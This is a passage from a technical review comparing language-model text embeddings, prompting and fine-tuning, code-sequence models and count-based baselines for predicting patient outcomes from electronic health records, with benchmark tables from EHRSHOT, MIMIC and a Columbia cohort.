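A second method uses the language model only to produce an embedding, from which a linear probe makes the prediction. Developers turn a finished language model into an embedding model by contrastive learning, which trains it to give similar embeddings to matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and different embeddings to unrelated texts. Qwen3-Embedding-8B takes an instruction followed by the record as input, and its internal state at the final end-of-text marker is the patient's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers.

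The instruction names the outcome, for example by asking for passages that answer the query "has the patient anemia". So the same record gets one embedding for anaemia and another for high potassium. Hegselmann and colleagues therefore had to encode 1,161,412 inputs, instead of the 406,379 needed for one embedding per patient and prediction time.

Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, usually through LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to each frozen weight matrix W:

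W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, and α sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Hegselmann and colleagues applied corrections to seven matrices in every layer, using rank 8 and an α of 32, which multiplies each correction by four. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B this way to answer Yes or No. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B, training a small classifier on top of it together with the corrections.

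Continued pretraining on serialised records also changes the weights, but it needs no labels. Gupta and colleagues found that leaving this step out lowered the AUROC on all four of their tasks. A hospital that uses this step again needs a large set of patient records, so it loses one of the advantages of a general model.

### How to write the record out

Hegselmann and colleagues write each code's description on its own line, with any value and unit, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens. Ruth's six events become five lines because they keep only the later of her two potassium tests.

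They then changed the format in many ways, always with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a linear probe trained on all the labelled patients in EHRSHOT. The table gives the average AUROC for each group of tasks, and the last column averages the four groups.

| Format | Hospital operations | Lab results | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, latest occurrence | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
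| The same with dates | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| List, first occurrence | 0.761 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.676 | 0.721 |
| The same with dates | 0.746 | 0.703 | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.703 |
| Markdown | 0.773 | 0.859 | 0.725 | 0.694 | 0.763 |
| JSON | 0.773 | 0.858 | 0.736 | 0.690 | 0.764 |
| YAML | 0.773 | 0.863 | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.761 |
| XML | 0.771 | 0.862 | 0.726 | 0.676 | 0.759 |

Keeping the first occurrence instead of the latest lowered scores the most, mainly on the lab tasks. This is unsurprising, since a potassium result from ten years ago does little to predict the next one. On new diagnoses, the first-occurrence list scored slightly higher, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

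Adding dates didn't help. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that current embedding models make little use of explicit times in a long list. Dates also take up tokens that could hold other entries. The code-sequence models in the previous section gained little from time information either, so the problem isn't specific to text.

The Markdown version gave the patient's demographics, then the 24 most common measurements, each with its last three values and a label of low, normal or high, and then the visits, newest first. It would have kept Ruth's March potassium result of 4.2. It did better than the list on lab results and worse on hospital operations and chest X-rays. The JSON, YAML and XML versions held the same content in other notations. Overall, the four structured formats scored within 0.01 of the plain list, and the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.025 either side of each average.

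Replacing the task-specific instruction with a generic one lowered the AUROC slightly, and removing the instruction lowered it further, especially on the lab tasks. Leaving out all diagnoses, all drugs or all procedures made little difference, but leaving out lab results hurt the lab tasks badly. Much of the information in a record therefore seems to appear in several places, but no single kind of entry on its own did as well as the full record.

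The embedding models, however, did worse beyond a certain context length. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did best with 4,096 tokens, half the default limit, and with only the last year of the record. Two other embedding models, built on Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, did best with 2,048 tokens or fewer and a window of one month or one week. Both got much worse at 8,192 tokens. The count-based model, in contrast, kept improving as the window grew.

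This weakens one objection to text, that serialisation uses up the context window and forces researchers to cut most of the history, because these models couldn't make good use of the history they did get. It also means that their results may reflect a patient's recent condition more than the course of a disease over many years. The figures come from the July 2026 journal article, for which the researchers published an author correction in October.

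Demirel and colleagues put a second language model in front of the embedding model. In one version, GPT-5 mini reads the serialised record and writes a summary for the task, with risk factors, protective factors and an overall assessment. In one example, the summary states that the patient's sodium has fallen from 138 to 131 and that she started hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, 12 days earlier. It adds that the drug lowers sodium most often in the first one or two weeks. That last fact isn't in the record, and it is the kind of knowledge that advocates of general models expect these models to add.

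With ten labelled patients per class, the summaries raised the average AUROC on the EHRSHOT tasks from about 0.60 for the plain text to 0.701. With all labels, they reached 0.772. When the researchers had the model remove the interpretation from the summaries and keep the facts, performance clearly fell with few labels and barely changed with many. General medical knowledge seems to help when labelled patients are scarce, and a classifier trained on enough patients doesn't need it.

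A second version standardises the input. GPT-5 mini reads 40 varied patient records and writes a template for the task that lists which facts to extract and how. Another model can turn the template into a script that fills it in for every patient, without further calls to a language model. The templates scored 0.649 with ten patients per class and 0.763 with all labels. To limit the cost, Demirel and colleagues ran their experiments on a subsample of some EHRSHOT tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

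### Prompting and fine-tuning small models

Direct prompting, without any rewriting, did badly on EHRSHOT. When Hegselmann and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Yes or No, its average AUROC was 0.611 with no examples and 0.636 with two solved cases in the prompt. Using four or six cases did not improve it further. The solved cases together could take up no more than 4,096 tokens, so adding cases left less room for each one. With six, each patient's record had to fit into fewer than 700 tokens.

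Other tests of small models gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.528 and 0.627 from Mistral-7B on their four MIMIC-IV tasks. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) compared models on three prediction tasks from the same dataset, and both Qwen3-1.7B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored far below every trained model. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered their AUROC further.

Fine-tuning helped less than one might expect. With eight labelled patients per class, the fine-tuned Yes/No model reached 0.632, about the same as with two solved cases in the prompt. It reached 0.708 with 64 patients per class and 0.719 with 128. The fine-tuned embedding model rose from 0.573 with eight patients per class to 0.717 with 128. A linear probe on the unchanged embedding model scored higher than both, at 0.733, with the same 128 patients per class.

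A likely reason is the number of weights to fit. The linear probe has 4,097, while the LoRA corrections have some 20 million, which is a lot to fit with 256 patients. Hegselmann and colleagues also lacked the resources to tune the training settings for each task. They chose one setting per model on two of the four task groups, with 8 and 16 patients per class, and used it throughout. The fine-tuned models read at most 4,096 tokens, but this probably didn't hurt their accuracy, as the unchanged model did best at that length. The confidence intervals of all three overlap widely, so the safest reading is that fine-tuning a model of this size brought no gain over the probe, which takes much less compute.

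A newer small model did much better at predicting death. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, gave Qwen3.5-9B the last year of each MIMIC-IV record as compact JSON and read the probabilities of its answers. They also tested MedJev, a model derived from Qwen3.5-9B. Developers had trained MedJev to answer structured questions, and the researchers then adapted it on MIMIC-IV notes. For comparison, they trained gradient-boosted trees on up to 1,000 labelled examples per task.

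| Task | Qwen3.5-9B, no labels | MedJev, no labels | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.902 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.650 | 0.671 | 0.684 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.664 | 0.688 | 0.719 |
| Hospital admission, two hours after arrival in emergency | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.824 |
| Hospital admission, at emergency triage | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.809 |

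General medical knowledge helps a lot in judging who is gravely ill, but whether a hospital admits a patient, and for how long, also depends on local practice, which a model can learn only from local data. The comparison on deaths also favors the language models because about 2% of admissions end in death, so 1,000 randomly chosen examples give the trees only around 20 deaths to learn from. MedJev's score may also be higher because it was adapted on notes from the same hospital as the test patients, so Qwen3.5-9B better shows what an off-the-shelf model can do.

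The predicted risks were far too high. MedJev's average estimate for death in hospital was 31%, while the true rate was 2.6%. The expected calibration error was 0.29 for MedJev and 0.43 for Qwen3.5-9B. This is the average gap between predicted risk and actual outcome rate across groups of patients with similar predicted risk.

A method known as Platt scaling can repair this with two numbers, a and b, fitted on local patients:

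p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · log(p/(1−p)) + b))

With 50 labelled patients, it reduced MedJev's calibration error for death to about 0.03. The ranking of patients stays the same as long as a is positive, so the AUROC doesn't change. A hospital that prompts a language model therefore still needs some labelled patients before it can use the predicted risks directly, though far fewer than it would need to train a classifier.

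### Larger models and clinical notes

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models predict patients' outcomes less well than conventional models trained on a hospital's own data, which is a common view. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that view by testing 15 large language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, five older language models and 11 conventional models.

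One study used structured data from MIMIC-IV consisting of 17 physiological measurements per day, without diagnosis or drug codes. GPT-4o predicted death from these measurements with an AUROC of 0.860 after the researchers improved the prompt and added examples. The best conventional model scored 0.800 when trained on ten patients and 0.943 when trained on all 8,750. The models received data from the whole hospital stay, including the last days of patients who died, which makes the task easier than it sounds.

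Results on notes were higher still. From discharge summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 identified the patients who had died with an AUROC of 0.979, and GPT-5 scored 0.976. But doctors write these summaries when the outcome is known. Although Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased", they acknowledge that the summaries still reveal the outcome, and they treat the test as classifying documents rather than making predictions.

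The fairer test uses notes from the first 24 hours after admission, taken from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston dataset. Without any training on the task, DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898. GatorTron, an older clinical language model fine-tuned for the task, had 0.880. The test set has only 200 patients, of whom 20 died, and with so few deaths an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing models on the same patients removes some of that noise, but a lead of 0.03 is still weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate than GatorTron. The test does show that a general model with no labelled patients can roughly match a specialised model trained on thousands.

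A large part of the case for text is that notes can be added to structured data, but the results are mixed. GPT-5 predicted readmission and death better when it had the discharge summary as well as the measurements, but it did best with the summary alone. For readmission, it scored 0.657 with the measurements alone, 0.738 with both, and 0.863 with the summary alone. For death, the scores were 0.813, 0.920 and 0.976. Zhu and colleagues tried changing the format and order of the two inputs, but the combination still often failed to beat the notes alone.

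Scores also vary widely between models that seem similar. In an earlier version of the study, Zhu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.873 for DeepSeek-V3 in predicting readmission from discharge summaries. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, scored 0.582 on the same patients. In both versions of the study, language models specialised in medicine had no consistent advantage over general ones. Yang and colleagues found the same in *EHRStruct*.

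Language models can also explain their predictions, and five clinicians rated the explanations in *ClinicRealm* on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations for deaths identified from discharge summaries averaged above 4 on accuracy, completeness and usefulness. For readmission predicted from the same summaries, accuracy averaged 2.8. The clinicians also reviewed 60 false alarms and found invented or wrong facts in 28% of them, such as a disease the patient did not have, so a fluent explanation does not guarantee that the prediction is based on the record.

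Fine-tuning looks more promising with a larger model and more varied training questions. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They split each of 702 hospital stays in MIMIC-III at a random moment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the notes from before the split and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. It then answered them from the later notes, producing 6,900 questions with yes or no labels.

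For each training question, the model wrote four answers, each with reasoning that ended in a probability p. An answer's reward was log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not. For example, a forecast of 20% gets −0.22 when the event doesn't happen and −1.61 when it does. Training made the answers with higher rewards more likely and updated only a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The average reward is highest when the stated probability equals the true one, so this reward trains calibration as well as ranking.

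Fine-tuning raised the AUROC on 500 held-out questions from 0.699 to 0.799 and lowered the Brier score from 0.199 to 0.145. GPT-5 without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.795 and a Brier score of 0.146. Before fine-tuning, the model's Brier score was no better than that from answering every question with the average rate of about 25%, so nearly all of its skill in estimating probabilities came from fine-tuning.

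The lead over GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful. The 500 questions come from only about 50 hospital stays, all at one hospital, and Gemini wrote both the questions and the labels. The researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which makes the training software they used. The improvement over the untrained model is large enough to take seriously. But the inputs were notes, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on coded records.

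Most of the poor results for direct prompting therefore come from small or older models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest models in *ClinicRealm*, date from August 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tests ten models, including the newer GPT 5.3, on artificial patients. No prompting method was consistently best. Chain-of-thought prompting raised Mistral Large's score from 0.578 to 0.699 on one task and lowered it from 0.301 to 0.246 on another. With a suitable prompt, Mistral Large could beat GPT 5.3 with a plain one, so testing a model with a single prompt can understate what it can do.

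*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests still newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, which averaged 0.703 over four types of answer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 0.666. The benchmark concerns auditing medical reasoning about a record rather than estimating a patient's risk, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the same models would predict outcomes on EHRSHOT or MIMIC-IV.

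## Which approach predicts better, with many labelled patients and with few

Benchmarks differ in their patients, outcomes and training data, so comparing scores from separate studies can't show which approach predicts better. The best evidence comes from studies that run several methods on the same patients. Hegselmann and colleagues did this on the 15 EHRSHOT tasks, comparing text embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, embeddings from the code-sequence model CLMBR-T-base, and gradient-boosted trees trained on code counts.

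### Three methods on the same Stanford patients

Both pretrained models stayed unchanged, and a logistic regression made the predictions from their embeddings. With all labelled patients used for training, the two pretrained models tied, and the count-based model scored slightly higher than both. The table gives the average AUROC for each group of tasks.

| Method | Hospital operations | Lab results | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray | Average |
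|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| Code-sequence model (CLMBR-T-base) | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.707 | 0.713 | 0.769 |
| Counts with boosted trees | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.686 | 0.777 |
| Both embeddings joined | 0.821 | 0.864 | 0.736 | 0.731 | 0.788 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend more than 0.02 on either side of each average, so all four overlap. The researchers therefore also compared the methods task by task. They resampled the test patients 10,000 times, recomputed the difference between two models each time, and used a stricter significance threshold because they ran 45 such tests.

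Qwen was significantly better than CLMBR-T-base on three tasks (low platelets, low sodium and high potassium) and significantly worse on two (anaemia and low blood sugar). Compared with the count-based model, it was significantly better on two (low blood sugar and chest X-rays) and significantly worse on three (low platelets, low sodium and anaemia). In each comparison, the other ten tasks showed no significant difference.

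Almost all of these wins and losses are on laboratory tasks, partly because those tasks have between 56,000 and 101,000 test labels each, while the tasks on hospital operations and new diagnoses have between 1,300 and 2,200. A lead of 0.009 for the counts on anaemia was statistically significant, but a lead of 0.062 on transfer to intensive care was not. A tie in this comparison often means that the test set was too small to show a difference.

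Hegselmann and colleagues appended CLMBR's 768-number embedding to Qwen's 4,096-number embedding and fitted one logistic regression to the result. This combined version did best on average, mainly because of the lab tasks, so the two models seem to pick up partly different information. But its lead of 0.011 over the count-based model is smaller than the margin of error, and the researchers did not test the lead on individual tasks.

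### Why the tie is hard to interpret

CLMBR-T-base and Qwen both scored 0.769, but that doesn't mean codes and text are equally good inputs. CLMBR-T-base was pretrained on data from the same hospital system as the test patients, so its weights reflect local habits, such as which tests Stanford's doctors order together. Qwen had no such pretraining. Elsewhere, Qwen came out slightly ahead in UK Biobank, while PORTER, which combines codes and language, beat text embeddings at Toronto's children's hospital.

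Qwen3-Embedding-8B also has about 57 times as many parameters as CLMBR-T-base, which has 141 million. Size clearly helped the text embeddings, because the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen averaged 0.759 and the 0.6-billion version, still four times as large as CLMBR-T-base, averaged 0.727. The code-sequence model therefore has far higher accuracy per parameter, but the experiment doesn't test how a much larger one would do on EHRSHOT. Epic's billion-parameter models would be the obvious candidates, but they were not included.

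CLMBR-T-base also has a context window of only 496 codes, while the average EHRSHOT patient has more than 6,000 events. For someone with a long stay in intensive care, the window may cover only the last few days. The count-based model uses the whole history.

The choice of classifier matters too. When Hegselmann and colleagues replaced the boosted trees with logistic regression, the average for the counts fell from 0.777 to 0.728. When they used boosted trees on Qwen's embeddings, the average fell from 0.769 to 0.742. Both drops are larger than any gap between the three single methods.

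Some outcomes are very rare, with 20 positive labels in the test set for lupus and 21 for coeliac disease. On coeliac disease, the counts beat Qwen by 0.130, but the confidence interval runs from a lead of 0.322 for the counts to a lead of 0.009 for Qwen. These two diseases account for about three quarters of the counts' lead over Qwen in the new-diagnosis group. Without them, the counts' overall lead would shrink from 0.008 to about 0.001.

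The average also gives each of the four task groups equal weight, so the single chest X-ray task affects the final figure as much as all six new diagnoses together. The counts did worst on that task. A hospital that cares mostly about early diagnosis would read the table differently from one that wants to predict X-ray findings.

### The case for simple counts

A third position is that neither kind of pretraining is worth the trouble when labels are plentiful. A model that uses counts of the entries in a patient's record needs no pretraining data or large neural network, and a doctor can see which entries drove a prediction. A hospital's archive also supplies many labels without chart review. For readmission, the record already shows whether a patient returned within 30 days.

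The counts in these studies are more refined than a plain tally. Hegselmann and colleagues started from the EHRSHOT version, which also counts each code under its parent categories, and added three things:

- separate counts for events 0–30, 30–180, 180–365 and more than 365 days before the prediction
- separate counts for each tenth of a test's range of results
- separate counts for results in words

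Suppose a model has to predict whether the hospital will admit Ruth on 9 September, after her potassium result and electrocardiogram. With the same invented cut-offs as before, part of her row looks like this:

| Feature | Last 30 days | 30–180 days | 180–365 days | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium, 4.9 or higher | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potassium, 4.1–4.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Essential hypertension | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
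| Any hypertensive disorder | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lisinopril 10 mg tablets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergency department visit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the text list that Qwen received, this row keeps both potassium results and roughly when they occurred, so a decision tree can learn that a normal value half a year ago followed by a high one now is a warning sign. The row loses the order of events within a period, so it doesn't show whether Ruth's doctor tested her potassium before or after prescribing lisinopril. But code-sequence models gained little from exact timing and time tokens in the tokenisation experiments, so this loss may not matter much.

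Older comparisons often used weaker count-based baselines. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) reprints earlier EHRSHOT results for predicting a long hospital stay, in which CLMBR had a higher AUPRC than boosted trees on counts at every training size, including 0.576 against 0.532 with all labels. After Hegselmann and colleagues added time periods and test results to the counts, the count-based baseline had an AUROC 0.012 higher than CLMBR-T-base on the same task, again with all labels. The measures differ, but the reversal suggests that part of the earlier advantage of pretraining came from weak baselines. Newer studies use more detailed counts. For example, the baselines in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) treat a creatinine result in the 70th to 80th percentile and one in the 90th to 100th as separate features.

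Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, took a much coarser approach and still did well. They assigned every diagnosis and drug to one of 388 broad sections, such as "ischaemic heart diseases" or "beta blocking agents", and counted separately for the last year and for everything earlier:

n(g, w) = number of events in period w whose code belongs to section g

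Each patient becomes a row of 776 numbers. Ruth's row would contain a 1 for hypertensive diseases, a 1 for the drug section that includes lisinopril, and 774 zeros. Her potassium results, the visit and the electrocardiogram would be missing because the researchers used only diagnoses and drugs.

They tested these counts on eight EHRSHOT tasks with two classifiers, LightGBM and TabPFN. LightGBM is a common version of boosted trees. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, and it predicts on a new table without further training. They also used both classifiers on CLMBR's embeddings. The third method was a pipeline in which a language model, either Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-14B, summarises the record for the task and a smaller text model predicts the outcome from the summary. They used only one label per patient for each task, so that patients with many visits did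 not dominate. The table shows the AUROC of the best variant of each method when that label was the patient's earliest.

| Task | Counts | CLMBR | Language-model summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| Hypertension | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
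| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| High blood lipids | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |

The counts scored highest on five tasks and the summaries on three, though two of the results are nearly ties. In AUPRC, the counts scored highest on six tasks and the summaries on two. When the researchers used each patient's latest label instead and left out readmission, which had become extremely rare, the counts had the highest AUROC on four of the seven tasks, the summaries on two and CLMBR on one.

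The counts look stronger by number of tasks won than by average score. Across the eight tasks, the summaries average 0.787 and the counts 0.781, because the summaries did so much better on lupus. The lupus result rests on few patients, since only about 100 people in the whole cohort had a positive label. Without lupus, the counts average 0.792 and the summaries 0.780.

CLMBR probably did worse here than it could have, because Gao and colleagues did not pair it with logistic regression, its usual classifier. The choice of classifier made a large difference. On transfer to intensive care, CLMBR's embeddings scored 0.746 with LightGBM and 0.825 with TabPFN, while on readmission LightGBM scored 0.064 higher than TabPFN. The study is therefore good evidence that simple counts can perform about as well as small language models, but weaker evidence that they beat CLMBR.

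Two further results help explain why such coarse counts work. Grouping the codes into sections improved the scores on every task, so much of the detail in medical codes seems to be noise for these tasks. Gao and colleagues also measured how much each feature contributed to the LightGBM predictions on four tasks, and the five most influential features always came from the last year of a patient's history. For pancreatic cancer, they were mostly disorders of the gallbladder, bile ducts and digestive system. If the recent past carries most of the information, a model that can follow a patient's history over decades has less of an advantage.

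### With few labelled patients

A count-based model learns every relationship between a code and an outcome from the labelled patients alone, so it should predict poorly when there are few of them. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this with the balanced few-shot protocol, repeating each experiment with five random draws of training patients.

With eight positive and eight negative examples, Qwen's embeddings significantly beat the count-based model on eight of the 15 tasks and lost on none. With 64 of each, Qwen won on one task and lost on two. Between 64 and 128 examples per class, the count-based model often matched or overtook both pretrained models. The next table shows Qwen's AUROC minus the count-based model's on some of the tasks.

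| Task | 8 per class | 64 per class | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | +0.194 | +0.020 | +0.022 |
| Pancreatic cancer | +0.167 | +0.011 | −0.022 |
| Transfer to intensive care | +0.069 | −0.041 | −0.062 |
| Anaemia | +0.032 | +0.004 | −0.009 |
| Low blood sugar | +0.024 | +0.034 | +0.061 |
| Chest X-ray findings | +0.026 | +0.021 | +0.036 |

Qwen's large lead over count-based models nearly disappeared by 64 examples per class on high potassium and pancreatic cancer, but Qwen stayed ahead on low blood sugar and chest X-rays at every training-set size. The number of examples count-based models need to catch up therefore depends on the outcome, and for a few outcomes they may never catch up.

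The few-shot comparison between the two pretrained models is much closer. On EHRSHOT, Qwen beat CLMBR-T-base on four tasks to one with eight examples per class and on three to two with 64, according to the October 2026 correction by Hegselmann and colleagues. The July 2026 version of the journal article had mistakenly given the figures from the UK Biobank experiment, which were two to none and four to none.

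The corrected figures show that Qwen had a modest lead that shrank with more labels, with ten ties at both sizes. The original figures had suggested that Qwen never lost and that its lead grew. On anaemia, CLMBR-T-base was clearly ahead throughout, by 0.067 with eight examples per class and by 0.056 with 64. By task group, Qwen was slightly ahead on new diagnoses and chest X-rays at most sizes, while CLMBR-T-base led on hospital operations from 16 examples upwards.

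The balanced samples in these experiments also differ from the data a hospital would have. A hospital that has found eight patients with pancreatic cancer has thousands without it, and the EHRSHOT protocol discards nearly all of them. The rarest outcomes also have too few positive cases. For example, the training set for coeliac disease has 62 positive labels, so a sample of 64 positive cases must contain repeats. The protocol doesn't test how the methods compare with eight positive cases and several thousand negative ones, which is a more practical question.

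Language models can do better with few labels than Qwen's plain embedding does. Demirel and colleagues got a gain from GPT-5 mini's task-specific summaries, and if it carries over to the full benchmark, text would have a clearer lead over both other approaches in the few-shot setting.

### Five million patients in New York

EHRSHOT is small and over-represents rare outcomes. Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *FoMoH*, used the records of about five million patients at Columbia University's medical centre and kept each outcome at its natural frequency. They tested no text-based language models, so their study only compares code-sequence models with count-based models.

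Three of the 14 tasks concern hospital stays: death and a stay of more than seven days, both predicted 48 hours after admission, and readmission within 30 days. The other 11 are diagnoses, from heart attack to schizophrenia, and include only patients who were already at risk. The schizophrenia task, for instance, covers people between 10 and 35 who already have another psychotic disorder. This restriction makes prediction harder because it excludes easy cases, such as a healthy child who is unlikely to have a stroke, but it brings the tasks closer to the decisions that doctors face.

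Pang and colleagues pretrained six code-sequence models from scratch on the Columbia data, each with about 120 million parameters, and put a logistic regression on top of each. CEHR-BERT and CORE-BEHRT learn to fill in hidden codes. CEHR-GPT, Llama and Mamba learn to predict the next code. MOTOR learns to predict the time until each of more than 8,000 events. Llama and Mamba are named after their network designs. This Llama has the same architecture as Meta's language models but was trained only on medical records.

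The baselines were strong. They used two sets of features. The first consisted of age and event counts, and the second added sums, minimums and maximums over the last day, week, month and year and over the full history. The study trained a logistic regression and boosted trees on each set and reports the best of these four combinations for each task. The table gives averages over the 14 tasks, and "All labels" means up to 100,000 labelled records per task.

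| Model | AUROC, 100 labels | AUROC, all labels | Calibration error, 100 labels | AUROC gap between groups, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| CEHR-GPT | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Mamba | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| CEHR-BERT | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Best count-based model | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

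Except for MOTOR, the code-sequence models did no better than the count-based models, and CORE-BEHRT did much worse. MOTOR scored 0.06 higher than the count-based models with 100 labels and 0.03 higher with all labels, where it beat the best count-based model on 11 of the 14 tasks, including death in hospital (0.941 against 0.914) and type 2 diabetes (0.809 against 0.714).

Count-based models had the highest scores on three tasks: stroke, schizophrenia and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer. The results with all labels only partly support Pang and colleagues' conclusion that conventional methods often do better on less common conditions. Count-based models scored highest on leukaemia, but at least one pretrained model scored higher than they did on coeliac disease, lupus and pancreatic cancer, which are also rare. The leukaemia result is also partly due to taking the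 best of four count-based combinations. Logistic regression on simple counts scored 0.720, while boosted trees on the same counts scored 0.491, no better than chance, so a hospital would have to find out in advance which of the two to use.

Coeliac disease also distorts this comparison, this time in MOTOR's favour. MOTOR scored 0.789 on it and the counts scored 0.581. That task accounts for about half of MOTOR's average lead with all labels, which would be about 0.015 without it. MOTOR still leads on ten of the other 13 tasks, so its advantage looks real but smaller than its average lead.

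The researchers repeated the comparison on six tasks in MIMIC-IV, pretraining the models again on that dataset. MOTOR scored highest on five, but the counts scored higher on readmission, with 0.750 against 0.736. MOTOR's average lead over the counts was 0.05 with few labels and 0.03 with many, similar to the results in New York.

MOTOR may have succeeded because it was trained to predict when events will happen, which is close to what the tasks require. CEHR-GPT, the runner-up, also learns to predict the time between events. But the six models also differ in their tokens and in the data they use, and Pang and colleagues did not vary these one at a time. The result also makes the EHRSHOT tie weaker evidence about code-sequence models as a whole. The Stanford comparison used CLMBR-T-base, which predicts the next code, and a model trained like MOTOR might have done better.

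### Calibration and differences between patient groups

With 100 labels, the count-based model was clearly better calibrated than any pretrained model, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.07 or 0.08. A plausible reason is that boosted trees learn very little from 100 examples and predict close to the average risk for everyone, which keeps calibration error low but barely distinguishes between patients. A logistic regression with 768 inputs can overfit 100 examples and predict extreme risks. With all labels, the error fell to about 0.01 for nearly every method.

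Schizophrenia is an exception even when the models are trained on all labels. The count-based model had the lowest calibration error, at 0.041, compared with 0.079 for MOTOR and 0.109 for CEHR-BERT. A hospital could correct such errors with Platt scaling.

Predictions from counts did worst on fairness, which Pang and colleagues measured as the difference in AUROC between one group of patients and everyone else. They compared groups by sex, race and how often people use healthcare. The average gap was 0.14 for counts and between 0.05 and 0.09 for the pretrained models. For heart attack prediction, the gap by healthcare use was 0.261 for counts and 0.081 for MOTOR.

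This may be because patients who rarely see a doctor have rows that are almost all zeros, while a pretrained model can draw on what it learned from millions of others with equally short records. The data on race are weak, because 62% of the Columbia patients have no recorded race and the study compared only Black and white patients. Some of the largest gaps are for rare diseases, where a few cases can change the AUROC substantially. However, all models were tested on the same patients, and the count-based method had the largest average gap in both New York and Boston, with few labels and with many. A hospital that looks only at the overall AUROC would miss this weakness of the simpler method.

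### One model for many tasks

Defenders of pretraining argue that it helps when labels are scarce and when a hospital wants to predict dozens of outcomes with the same model. They can still accept that count-based models are good enough for a single outcome with many labels.

The results partly support the argument that pretrained models help most when labels are scarce. On EHRSHOT, their advantage over counts is large with eight examples per class and mostly gone by 64 to 128. At Columbia, only MOTOR had a clear advantage with 100 labels. Adding labels helped more than using a better model. Switching from counts to MOTOR with 100 labels raised the average AUROC by 0.06, while training the count model on the full set of labels instead of 100 raised it by 0.13. A hospital that can get labels from its own archive should probably do that first. With no labels, a count model can't be trained,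 so the choice is between prompting a language model and simulating patients' futures with a code-sequence model.

The Columbia study also offers a rough test of the argument about many tasks. Pretraining MOTOR took 1.5 days on a server with four high-end graphics processors, and fitting its classifiers for all tasks took another 0.3 days. Building the features and fitting the count-based models took 11 days on the same server. Much of that time went into tuning, as the boosted trees on the richer features alone involved a search through 100 settings for each task. A hospital that used standard settings would need far less time. Still, each new outcome adds to the computing time of the count-based models, while MOTOR's embeddings are computed only once for each patient and prediction date.

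This advantage is smaller for text embeddings like those Hegselmann and colleagues used, because the language model has to reread the whole record for each task-specific instruction, and each reading takes far longer than with CLMBR-T-base.

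## Whether a model still works at another hospital or in another country

CLMBR-T-base tied with the text embeddings on patients from Stanford, the hospital system whose records it was pretrained on. Few hospitals can pretrain a model on millions of their own patients, so most would have to use one pretrained on another hospital's. The new site can then differ from the old one in its code system, its patients, how its staff give care, and the period its records come from.

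Coding systems use different codes even for very common conditions. Ruth's hypertension is SNOMED/59621000 in her record, but in ICD-9, which American hospitals used until October 2015, the code is 401.9.

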